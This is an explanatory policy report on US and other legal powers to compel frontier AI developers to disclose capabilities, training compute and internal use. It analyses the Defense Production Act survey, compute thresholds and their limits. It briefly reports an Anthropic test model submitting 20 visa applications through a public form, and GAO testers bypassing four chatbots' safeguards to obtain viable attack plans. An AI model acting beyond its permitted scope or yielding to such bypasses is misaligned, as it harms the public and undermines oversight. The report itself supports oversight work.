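# Legal powers to make AI developers disclose what their models can do

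## What a power to compel disclosure consists of

A disclosure power is a legal power to make a company give information to a government, or publish it, with a penalty for refusing. Governments have long used such powers in risky industries, and since 2023 some have begun to apply them to AI developers, usually for frontier models, which are among the most capable general AI models of their time. From 2023 to 2025 the United States used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defense, to question AI developers. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 also impose disclosure duties. Coverage is patchy, however, and according to a CNA explainer of September 2026, no broad US law requires developers to tell the public about dangerous behavior or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm.

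### Why governments depend on developers

Anyone can examine a model that is on sale. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators got past each model's safeguards in less than 12 hours and put together attack plans that GAO judged largely viable. GAO ran too few trials to compare the four products.

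It could not have done so with a model that its developer had never released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the sources of information that usually reach a regulator whether or not the company cooperates: user reports, outside research, press coverage and scrutiny by rivals. A model used only internally, by the company's own staff and systems, produces none of these. Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols and results before and during testing.

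A company can use a model for a long time before outsiders see it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer on internal deployment, describes companies using systems internally well before release. It says they might never release their best ones, because the most valuable use of such a model may be research on its successor.

Governments also have too few people who could interpret what they found. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may lock in a mistake but waiting may leave the public exposed. Compulsory disclosure is one way to collect evidence before deciding on the other rules.

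### Promises and duties

Companies tell governments some things voluntarily. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including promises to share information about dangerous capabilities and to report publicly on what their models can do. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

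Wang and colleagues based those scores only on what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and for most of the commitments the companies had never promised to publish anything. A zero may mean that a company broke its promise or only that it published nothing. An outsider cannot tell which, and both are about equally unhelpful to a government trying to learn what a model can do.

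A legal duty applies even to a company that would rather not disclose, and it penalises refusal. Official statements can obscure whether such a duty exists. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as voluntary, but President Trump called it "morally binding". The following month a White House task force declared that reporting AI incidents was a national security duty and not a voluntary step, yet UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* identified no means of monitoring compliance and no sanction. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) describes the head of the same task force as still considering mandatory reporting on 17 October. Without a penalty or a legal basis, such a declaration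 is a request from a powerful customer and regulator rather than a disclosure power, though companies may well comply.

Good conduct by some developers does not remove the difficulty either. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the leaders of the two companies called for tighter rules and pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. Outsiders have no comparable way to learn of a model that should have prompted a pause but did not.

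### The test case

A hypothetical developer makes the powers easier to compare. It has $2 billion in annual revenue and sells an older model in the United States and the European Union. It has also trained a new model with 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 5 × 10^13 tokens (word fragments), which took about 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. The developer has not released the new model, but its own researchers use it and now finish their projects in half the time.

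A regulator could buy access to the older model but would learn almost nothing from it about the new one. The information it would want about the new model falls into five kinds, which differ in who besides the developer might be able to supply it.

| Kind of information | In the test case | Who else could know |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans and compute | One run of 3 × 10^26 operations, its dates and its data center | A cloud company, if the developer rents its chips |
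| Capability test results | Scores on tests of hacking, biology or research skill | Nobody without access to the model |
| Incidents | An occasion when the model entered an outside computer system | The victim, if it notices and can trace the cause |
| Internal use | Which teams use the model, what it may do unsupervised, the halved project times | Staff |
| Safety procedures | Rules on when to test and who can stop a training run | Any reader, once the company publishes them |

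The halved project times fall under internal use because the speed-up shows in a developer's work and need not show in its weapons and hacking tests. A developer could truthfully report every score on those tests without mentioning that its research had doubled in speed. Proposals to address this gap are recent. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

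Incident reports have the opposite weakness, because they concern things that have already gone wrong. Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator who receives only these reports learns about the accident but not the months of ordinary operation before it. Even the affected party may need the developer's help to understand what happened. According to UA.News, a State Department official said Anthropic had informed the department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. Safety procedures are the easiest disclosure to publish but reveal the least about any particular model, since a company can describe an excellent testing process without giving any results.

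### Six questions for every power

Two laws may both "require disclosure" and have little else in common. Six questions bring out the differences.

1. **Whom does the power cover?** Legislators can draw the circle by the size of a model, the size of the company or both. Anthropic's own proposed framework, as summarized in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), combines the two: a company falls under it by training a very large model and also passing one of two money tests, annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. The spending test would catch a rich laboratory that sells nothing.

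2. **What triggers the duty?** It may be a training run above a certain size, a release, a date in the calendar, an accident or a letter from an agency. A duty that starts at release never starts for the new model in the test case. A letter has a different defect, which Kwon and Casper call circular: the agency needs to know that a model exists before it can ask about it, and for an internal model that is the very fact it lacks.

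3. **What must the company say?** A summary of a risk assessment and the test data behind it are very different documents. With only the summary, the agency has to take the company's description of its model on trust.

4. **Who receives it?** Publication lets rivals, journalists and academics look for errors, but a company will resist publishing trade secrets, and some results (a working method of attack, say) should not be public. A confidential filing can go deeper, though it helps only if the agency employs someone able to read it.

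5. **How can anyone check it?** Inspectors, outside auditors, access to the model and protected whistleblowers are the main options. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force, said in October 2026 that the government should be able to verify safety claims independently, and discussed auditors who report to company boards while officials keep the power to check, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

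6. **What is the penalty?** A fine has to be set against what silence is worth to the company. For a developer whose research has doubled in speed, a few months of secrecy could be worth a great deal.

### Counting training compute

Several laws answer the first two questions with a number. Training compute is the total count of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, usually in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The common rule of thumb for estimating it is:

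training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from how training works. For each token, the model makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. That is two operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which costs about twice as much again, or four operations. For the test case the sum is 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP. (Some models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those only the active ones count.)

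The rule agrees reasonably well with official figures. The European Commission's *General FAQ* associates 10^23 FLOP with a model of one billion parameters trained on a large dataset, which by the rule would be about 17 trillion tokens.

A second method starts from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. The test case would therefore occupy 100,000 of these chips for about 16 weeks, and longer in practice, because real training runs do not keep chips at full speed. A cloud company can count chip-hours without seeing the model, whereas the formula requires the developer's design figures.

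### The case for compute thresholds, and its limits

Heim and Koessler defend compute as the best available trigger, for mostly practical reasons. Compute is easy to calculate. Developers have to budget for chips and electricity before a large run, so a law can require notice of a model that does not yet exist, which a capability test could not do. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A company can tune a model to score lower on a particular benchmark, but it cannot cut compute without weakening the model if its training methods stay the same. A compute trigger also exempts most small developers. At the chip rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, which puts the test case near $210 million, more than most universities and start-ups can afford.

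The weak point is the condition "with its training methods fixed". Suppose the developer in the test case learns to train four times as efficiently. It could then reach the same capability with 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, for instance by halving both the parameters and the tokens. The researchers' projects would still take half the time, and everything a government might worry about would be unchanged. But the model would now fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the 2023 US executive order, while remaining above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

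A fourfold gain is plausible. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a fourfold gain takes between about four and 15 months. The developer would need a thirtyfold gain to fall below 10^25 as well, which takes between about ten months and three years. Anyone choosing a threshold has to allow for that range. Heim and Koessler reply that this is ordinary technical progress and not evasion. That is fair to the developer, but the regulator still doesn't get the report.

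Developers can also stay below a training-compute threshold in other ways. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refining a model after its main training run can improve it as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. When they wrote, this work typically used about 1% of the original compute, but that figure is probably out of date because developers have since put more of their effort into this stage. A company can also use more compute when the model is running, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 with enough of this extra computation. Those figures are illustrative, not measured, but the thresholds Ansari surveys all ignore compute used this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)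 adds distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The developer in the test case could do this because it already owns the larger model.

Even an exact count of operations would be a limited guide to danger. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk, but each of these relationships is only approximate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore treats compute as a worse guide to risk than capability, which is itself imperfect. DeepSeek's models, for example, fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, yet US government testing indicated that they were far easier to hijack than comparable American models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

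Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy" and want it only as a first filter, with capability tests deciding what safeguards a model needs. Ansari, a critic, would also keep it as a pre-screen. Models that the filter misses are a harder problem. Users, academics and the GAO can still find out what a released model does, but an internal model below the threshold may go unnoticed because it in effect faces no other check.

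Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while, but it would also cover more harmless models and, as computing gets cheaper, smaller companies. A trigger based on revenue or research spending does not depend on training efficiency, and the developer in the test case would meet a $500 million revenue test in either version. But if the law applies only to companies that have both the revenue and a model above 10^26 FLOP, the more efficient developer escapes it despite having $2 billion in revenue.

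## The Defense Production Act survey of AI developers, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, created the first US reporting duty to use a compute threshold. Federal agencies generally need authority from Congress to impose duties on private companies, and Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) for this one. As Bullock (2024) explains in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Congress passed the Act during the Korean War to support military production. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of national defense to include energy, space, homeland security and critical infrastructure. Much of the DPA concerns the supply of goods, but the Biden administration questioned AI developers under section 705, which concerns information.

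### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act entitles the President to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The President may also require reports, make people keep records, inspect their premises and property, and take testimony under oath. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" for administering the Act.

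In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. The government usually gathers information for these studies through an industrial base survey, a mandatory questionnaire sent to companies in the industry.

Under the section, a competent official must first define the inquiry's scope and purpose, and the government must make sure that no responsible agency already holds adequate data. The second condition was easy to meet for unreleased AI models.

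If a company refuses to answer, the government can seek criminal penalties or use a civil process. A court can fine anyone who willfully fails to comply up to $10,000, imprison them for up to a year, or both. The developer in the test case, with $2 billion in annual revenue, takes in $10,000 in less than three minutes. The prison term is a more serious threat, at least to the executive who decides to withhold the answers. In the civil process, the government issues a subpoena and can then ask a federal court to enforce it. A company that disobeys the court is in contempt. Section 705 doesn't cap the punishment for contempt, so a rich company probably has more to fear from the civil process.

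Section 705(d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing a company's answers if the company requests confidential treatment or the President deems the information confidential. The bar does not apply if the President determines that withholding the information is contrary to the interest of the national defense. Officials who willfully disclose protected answers face the same maximum penalty as companies that willfully refuse to answer.

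### From the President to the Bureau of Industry and Security

A 2012 executive order delegated the survey power to the Department of Commerce, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that also restricts exports of advanced chips. BIS set out its procedures in the Federal Register (2015). BIS chooses recipients by how likely they are to have relevant information, whatever their size. Even a supplier several transactions removed from the final product may receive a questionnaire. The questions may cover research and development, suppliers, customers, finances and business strategy.

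Under the regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reproduces for survey recipients, a company that gives totals where BIS asked for specifics has not complied. Nor can a company refuse to answer because it signed a private non-disclosure agreement. BIS can grant more time, though generally no more than two weeks. It can also choose to exempt a company that has no physical presence in the United States or has been in business for less than a year. The second exemption could matter in AI, where a well-funded start-up might train a large model in its first year.

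Before 2024, BIS had used this survey authority mainly for one-off studies, each a long assessment of an industry at a particular moment. Bullock notes that it completed one on artificial intelligence in 1994.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

Section 4.2(a) of the order gave Commerce 90 days to impose reporting duties on two groups. The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained, widely applicable AI model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and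 evading human control through deception. The definition included models with safeguards against these uses.

These companies had to give the government information on an ongoing basis about:

1. **Training.** Current and planned work on such models, and the physical and cyber protections around the training process.
2. **Model weights.** Who owns and possesses the weights, and how the company protects them from theft.
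3. **Test results.** How the model performed in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful or unexpected behavior, and what the company did to meet its safety objectives.

The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, a set of connected machines that could train such a model. They had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

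The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had conducted on four subjects:

- whether the model lowers the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors;
- whether it can discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
- whether it can use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
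- whether it can replicate itself or spread.

The wording "any tests they had conducted" was weak because it required companies to report results but not to run tests. A developer that had never examined biological risk could truthfully report nothing about it. Companies that did test had no common method to follow, as Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before they were released to the public. Section 4.2(a) could help officials find that out, but it gave them no power to delay a release.

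The order also supplied technical thresholds for Commerce to use until it set its own. BIS later proposed some changes to them:

| What triggers a report | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Unchanged |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
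| Computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, links above 100 gigabits per second, all in one data center | Capacity above 10^20, links above 300 gigabits per second, no requirement that the machines share a site |

The model and cluster thresholds are reasonably consistent. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days at full speed. But slower hardware can cross the model threshold while staying well below the cluster threshold. The 100,000 A100 chips that would need about 16 weeks to train the test case's new model together perform roughly 3 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a third of the cluster threshold, so a developer using them would have to report the model but not the cluster.

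In 2023, the 10^26 threshold was aimed at the next generation of models. *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, a news report from January 2024, cites a congressional study suggesting that the threshold was slightly above the compute used for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent its mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Around the same time, Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo spoke about the survey at an event at Stanford. According to *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, she said it would require companies to tell her department "every time they train a new large language model" and to share the safety data. She did not say what the government might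 do with the information.

Very little is known about the responses to the survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later described the survey in two documents. Its proposed rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), confirms that BIS collected information responsive to the executive order. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the exercise a "pilot survey". Neither document names any recipient, gives the number of recipients, reproduces the questions or summarizes the answers. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* refers only to "select companies".

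Seven months after the survey, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, which is the closest thing to a public finding. The range is strangely wide for an agency that had just questioned the industry. BIS may have given a wide range to protect confidential answers, or it may have been unsure even with the answers. It also said the compute threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", which suggests that few developers had crossed it by then.

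BIS also had few people to interpret what it received. For the 2025 fiscal year, it asked for an extra $5.6 million and three new positions to carry out all of section 4.2, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Export Administration*. That work included monitoring foreign use of US cloud services as well as surveying developers.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The order required information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide, so BIS proposed a permanent reporting system on 11 September 2024. The rule never took effect, because President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the date given in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The proposal is still the most detailed federal plan for questioning AI developers from this period, and it would have worked as follows.

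1. **Notice.** Four times a year, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company emails BIS if it is conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or plans to within six months. The same applies to acquiring or building a large cluster.
2. **Questions.** BIS replies with a questionnaire, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer.
3. **Corrections.** If the notice or the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit, as many times as necessary.
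4. **Follow-up.** BIS may ask further questions to clarify the answers. The company has seven days for these, though it can request more time.
5. **Leaving the system.** A company with no further runs or clusters to report keeps confirming this for seven more quarters. After that it can stop until it has something to report again.

The duty covered every US citizen and permanent resident, everyone located in the country, and every organization formed under US law, including its foreign branches. There was no revenue test. In practice, the compute thresholds were almost the only limit on who had to report. BIS expected the reporting to take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies split those hours equally, each would need about eight working weeks of one person's time, a trivial expense compared with a frontier training run.

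BIS's questionnaire had to cover the order's three subjects: training, weights and test results. The rule added a fourth, which covered other information about safety and reliability and any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The questions could also go beyond these four subjects. In its explanation of the rule, BIS said the red-team results it needed included the four kinds in the order, from biological weapons to self-replication. Its press release also mentioned chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

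Because section 705 exists to support the national defense, BIS had to explain how each kind of information it wanted would serve that purpose. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable and hard to attack. It also argued that test results on weapons and hacking would help it prepare the defense industry for enemies who used the same models. Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog, advised contractors that officials might also use the survey to identify models secure enough for defense applications. A developer hoping for a defense contract would therefore have some reason to present its model favorably.

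### What the developers asked to change

BIS received 50 comments on the proposal, according to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*. Bullock summarizes the comments from two companies that the rule would have covered. Neither company objected to compulsory reporting as such.

Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of four times, allow more time to answer questions, change some definitions, and handle the answers securely. Less frequent reporting could have left BIS unaware of some training runs until they had finished. A 16-week run is longer than the gap between two quarterly dates, so at least one notice would fall due while it was under way. With six months between dates, a company could start and finish the whole run in the gap. It would still have to report in advance any run that it was already planning at the previous date,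 and companies seldom decide on a $210 million training run at short notice, so the change would mostly affect runs that a company brought forward or planned late.

OpenAI went further, asking BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it only for ensuring that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available, a purpose taken from the order. Standard questions would have let companies prepare and let BIS compare their answers, but they would also have removed the rule's most unusual feature, BIS's freedom to change its questions as models changed. That freedom was valuable because models may develop worrying capabilities that nobody anticipated a year earlier.

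### The test case before and after training

Suppose the rule had been in force and the developer in the test case had planned to start training its new model on 1 June. The notice due on 15 January would cover plans up to 15 July, so BIS would learn of the run four and a half months before it began. If BIS replied promptly, it could have answers about the planned compute and the security of the data center by early March. A plan made in February would first appear in the April notice, six weeks before training began. BIS would learn of the run after it had started only if the developer made its plan after 15 April, in which case BIS would hear of it on 15 July.

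The duty to report applied to planning and training, so the developer would have had to report even if it never intended to release the model. This was the main strength of the American design for a regulator worried about internal use.

The design worked less reliably once training ended. At full speed on the A100 chips, the run would finish in late September, and the most informative tests would come afterwards, on the completed model. If the developer was planning another large run within six months, as many frontier developers would be, its October notice would lead to a new questionnaire, in which BIS would have to ask about the red-team results of "any developed" dual-use foundation model, including the one it had just finished.

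Under the text of the regulation, using a finished model was not a reportable activity, so a developer that planned no new training run and only used a model it had already trained would owe BIS just a quarterly email confirming that it had no new runs or clusters to report. BIS's explanation of the rule describes a stricter duty, under which the company would confirm that nothing in its last report had changed, and new test results would presumably count as a change. BIS would have needed to settle this difference in a final rule. It could also have sent the developer a separate survey under its 2015 procedures, which do not depend on a training run.

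The more efficient variant of the model, trained with 7.5 × 10^25 operations, would not itself trigger a report. But the developer would still have to notify BIS and answer a questionnaire if it bought or built a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. BIS could then try to ask about the variant, because the rule's definition of a dual-use foundation model contains no compute figure. The developer might object that BIS had said it intended the reporting requirements to apply only to models that met its technical conditions. If the developer rented chips from a cloud company instead, the cloud company would report the cluster and the developer might report nothing.

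The rule also did not say whether developers should add together the compute from separate stages of training. It defined training to include fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training run, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. If a model's main run used 7.5 × 10^25 operations and later stages used another 3 × 10^25, only the combined total would pass the threshold, so the counting method could determine whether the developer had to tell BIS about the model.

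### Whether BIS could have asked about faster research

None of the four red-team subjects covers the speed of a developer's research. Self-replication comes closest, but a model can speed up research without copying itself.

BIS could probably have asked developers directly about research that accelerates itself. The rule's list of subjects was a minimum, and its catch-all for national security risks was broad enough to include such research. (BIS attributed the catch-all to the executive order, but section 4.2(a) of the order contains no such item, so the authority for it would have had to come from section 705.) The 2015 Federal Register notice already allowed surveys to cover research and development and business strategy. How quickly American laboratories can produce better models is also a fairly ordinary question about competitiveness, which BIS treats as part of an industry's ability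 to support the national defense.

BIS faced some procedural limits. It had to define the purpose of its inquiry, and the Paperwork Reduction Act requires the White House budget office to review surveys before they go out. BIS planned to rely on an existing approval that covered questions about research and development and left room for a few unusual ones, so a question about research speed would probably have fit.

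A larger obstacle was that BIS would have had to think to ask about this. The rule required the developer to answer BIS's questions, but not to volunteer that its researchers were working twice as fast. This is a milder form of Kwon and Casper's circularity problem, since BIS would know that the model existed but not which of its effects to ask about.

The wording of the questions would also have mattered. A developer asked whether its model "accelerates research" could reply that some staff find it helpful or, perhaps truthfully, that it had never measured the effect. Because Section 705 covers record-keeping as well as reports, BIS could have tried to make developers log how long comparable projects took with and without the model, and then asked for the individual figures, but it did not propose this.

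### Checking the answers, and who would have seen them

The reporting system relied on documents that the companies wrote themselves. Section 705 allows inspections and sworn testimony, but the proposed rule did not schedule either. BIS could have used the cluster reports to partly check what companies said about compute. If a company owned a very large cluster but reported no large training run, BIS could have asked what the machines were being used for. The cluster reports would not have helped BIS check claims about what a model could do or how the company's staff used it.

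A developer's own employees are the most likely source of an outside check on internal use. The IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment from a policy institute, recommended a voluntary channel for individual staff and third parties to report to BIS. An engineer could have used it to point out that a developer's truthful answers to the questionnaire had missed something important.

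The public would have seen nothing about any particular model, because the survey regulations treat every answer as confidential, whether or not the company requests it. Only the Under Secretary who heads BIS can lift that protection, on national defense grounds. There were good reasons for secrecy, since a collection of the leading AI companies' training plans, security measures and known weaknesses would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service. BIS itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited advice on how to store it. But secrecy would also have prevented outside researchers from using the answers to identify questions BIS had missed.

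## Whether the Defense Production Act can still be used this way

BIS questioned AI developers under section 705 of the DPA, as required under Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but a President cannot repeal a statute, so section 705 survived.

### What the revocation ended

Three days after revoking Biden's order on 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new goal of American dominance in AI. BIS never finalized its proposed reporting rule, so the rule never became binding and no developer had to file quarterly notices.

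The revocation did not affect the 2012 order, which still delegates the survey power to Commerce, or section 705(d), which still protects the answers that companies gave in 2024. If section 705 covers AI developers at all, Commerce could lawfully have sent them another survey the day after the revocation.

### Whether the Act is only for emergencies

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, objected to the whole approach in its comment on the proposed rule. According to Bullock's summary, the foundation saw the DPA as an emergency statute that officials should not use in normal times for purposes with no direct connection to defense production. Several prominent Republicans had made similar complaints since late 2023. The complaints stemmed from a worry about the separation of powers. Congress gave Presidents unusual control over industry in wartime, and a President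 who can use that control at any time, over any industry, has less need to ask Congress for new laws.

The complaint extends beyond Biden and AI. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have stretched the idea of national defense to make the Act a general tool of economic intervention, though he mainly criticizes subsidies.

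Bullock accepts that critics can reasonably call AI reporting under the DPA bad policy, but he thinks their legal argument is weak. He relies partly on a 2021 paper by James Baker, a former federal judge. Baker expected controversy if the government used section 705 on AI companies, but concluded that the section "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong."

The text of the Act supports Bullock and Baker on emergencies, because section 705 has no emergency condition. H.R. 7688, a bill now before Congress, would add one to Title I, the part of the Act that lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President could then use Title I only for a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill's drafters evidently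 thought they had to write this condition in, and they proposed nothing similar for section 705. A pending bill is weak evidence of what earlier Congresses meant, but this one fits the plain reading of the Act.

Bullock reports that in 1992, after signing a renewal of the DPA, President George H. W. Bush said that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses. He seems to have objected to the power without denying that it existed. In 2003 Congress confirmed that section 705 covers studies of the industrial base, which suggests that it did not share his concern.

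### Whether AI counts as national defense

The Act's definition of national defense covers programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, the protection of critical infrastructure, and "any directly related activity". It does not mention AI. Congress has widened the definition before, adding emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003, and H.R. 7688 would add public health emergencies. A challenger could argue that Congress would have added AI if it wanted the Act to cover it.

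The best reply is that the definition mostly lists purposes rather than products. It doesn't mention aircraft or computer chips either, and BIS can plainly survey the companies that make them. Presidents have also read the definition broadly. In April 2026 Trump determined that natural gas transmission, processing and storage were essential to national defense, and Bullock notes that the government used the Act to supply California with gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. But both examples involved other parts of the Act, so they help show what "national defense" can include but not how far section 705 reaches.

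Section 705's second requirement is that the information serve the enforcement or administration of the Act. I think this gives a challenger stronger grounds than the first. Administering the Act mostly means deciding what the government should buy, prioritize or subsidize. Some of BIS's AI questions fit that purpose much better than others.

Questions about training plans and computing clusters fit the Act well. BIS argued that it needed to know whether the government should stimulate the development of more advanced models, and the Act's subsidy powers exist to carry out that kind of decision. Results of hacking tests bear on critical infrastructure, while results of biological tests bear on homeland security and could perhaps justify stockpiling medical supplies. Questions about self-replication have the loosest connection, since it is hard to name a purchase or subsidy that would depend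 on the answer. So BIS could most easily defend its questions about industrial capacity, including one about the faster research in the test case, though a safety regulator might care more about the test results.

### From single surveys to permanent reporting

BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys, but its proposed rule had no end date. Bullock argues that nothing in the DPA prevents a survey from continuing indefinitely, and the wording gives his argument some support. Congress allowed the President to obtain information "by regulation" and to make companies keep records, and both powers suit a continuing duty better than a single questionnaire.

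The Act also has a precedent for regular reporting, although it helps both sides. American arms exporters must report to Commerce every year on certain side deals with foreign buyers, such as a promise to build a factory in the buyer's country. But Congress wrote that duty into the Act expressly, and a challenger could argue that it would not have needed to if section 705 already allowed permanent reporting.

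The statute requires an inquiry's scope and purpose to be defined in advance. That is simple for one questionnaire but harder for a permanent system in which BIS could change its questions every quarter and ask about any activity that raised national security concerns. BIS could have reduced the risk of failing this requirement by issuing a written statement of purpose with each set of questions.

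The requirement to check for existing government data would also matter more than it did in 2024. California now receives some reports from frontier developers, so BIS would have to explain what was missing from them.

### What recent Supreme Court cases change

The Supreme Court has made it easier to challenge federal agencies in two ways, the first of which is the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The Court is especially suspicious when an agency claims to find such a power in an old statute it has never used that way.

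BIS's rule was small, although a permanent AI reporting system under a 1950 law is new and AI is politically important. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court used the major questions doctrine against a plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt. BIS's rule would have cost companies little and left them free to train and release whatever they liked. To treat it as a major question, a court would have to count the importance of AI in general, or the regulation that might follow. Even then, section 705 expressly authorizes the collection of information. The doctrine would be a much bigger threat if Commerce tried to use the DPA to block the release of a model.

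The second change came in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), when the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what "national defense" means and whether BIS's questions help to administer the Act. But they must still respect discretion that Congress has clearly given to an official, and Congress let the President collect what is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". *Loper Bright* therefore matters most for how far section 705 reaches, and much less for which questions BIS chooses to ask within those limits.

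Invoking national security does not guarantee that a President will win in court. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court held that an emergency-powers law allowing the President to "regulate" imports did not allow him to impose tariffs. The government would have a better argument under section 705, because it would be using the section for what the section describes. A single survey about AI supply, security and defense-related capabilities would probably survive a challenge. A permanent rule with an open-ended list of safety questions would be more vulnerable, though I expect most of it would still stand.

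No court has ruled on any of this. Bullock noted that a lawsuit would probably have to come from a developer covered by the rule, and that no leading developer seemed inclined to sue. In October 2024 he predicted that the reporting requirements would last unless the next administration changed course, which it did.

### The expiry date

Section 705 is also temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the Act's four permanent provisions, which limit wage and price controls, protect companies from liability for complying with the Act, allow voluntary agreements with industry, and authorize reviews of foreign investment. The rest of the Act, including the survey power, ends unless Congress renews it.

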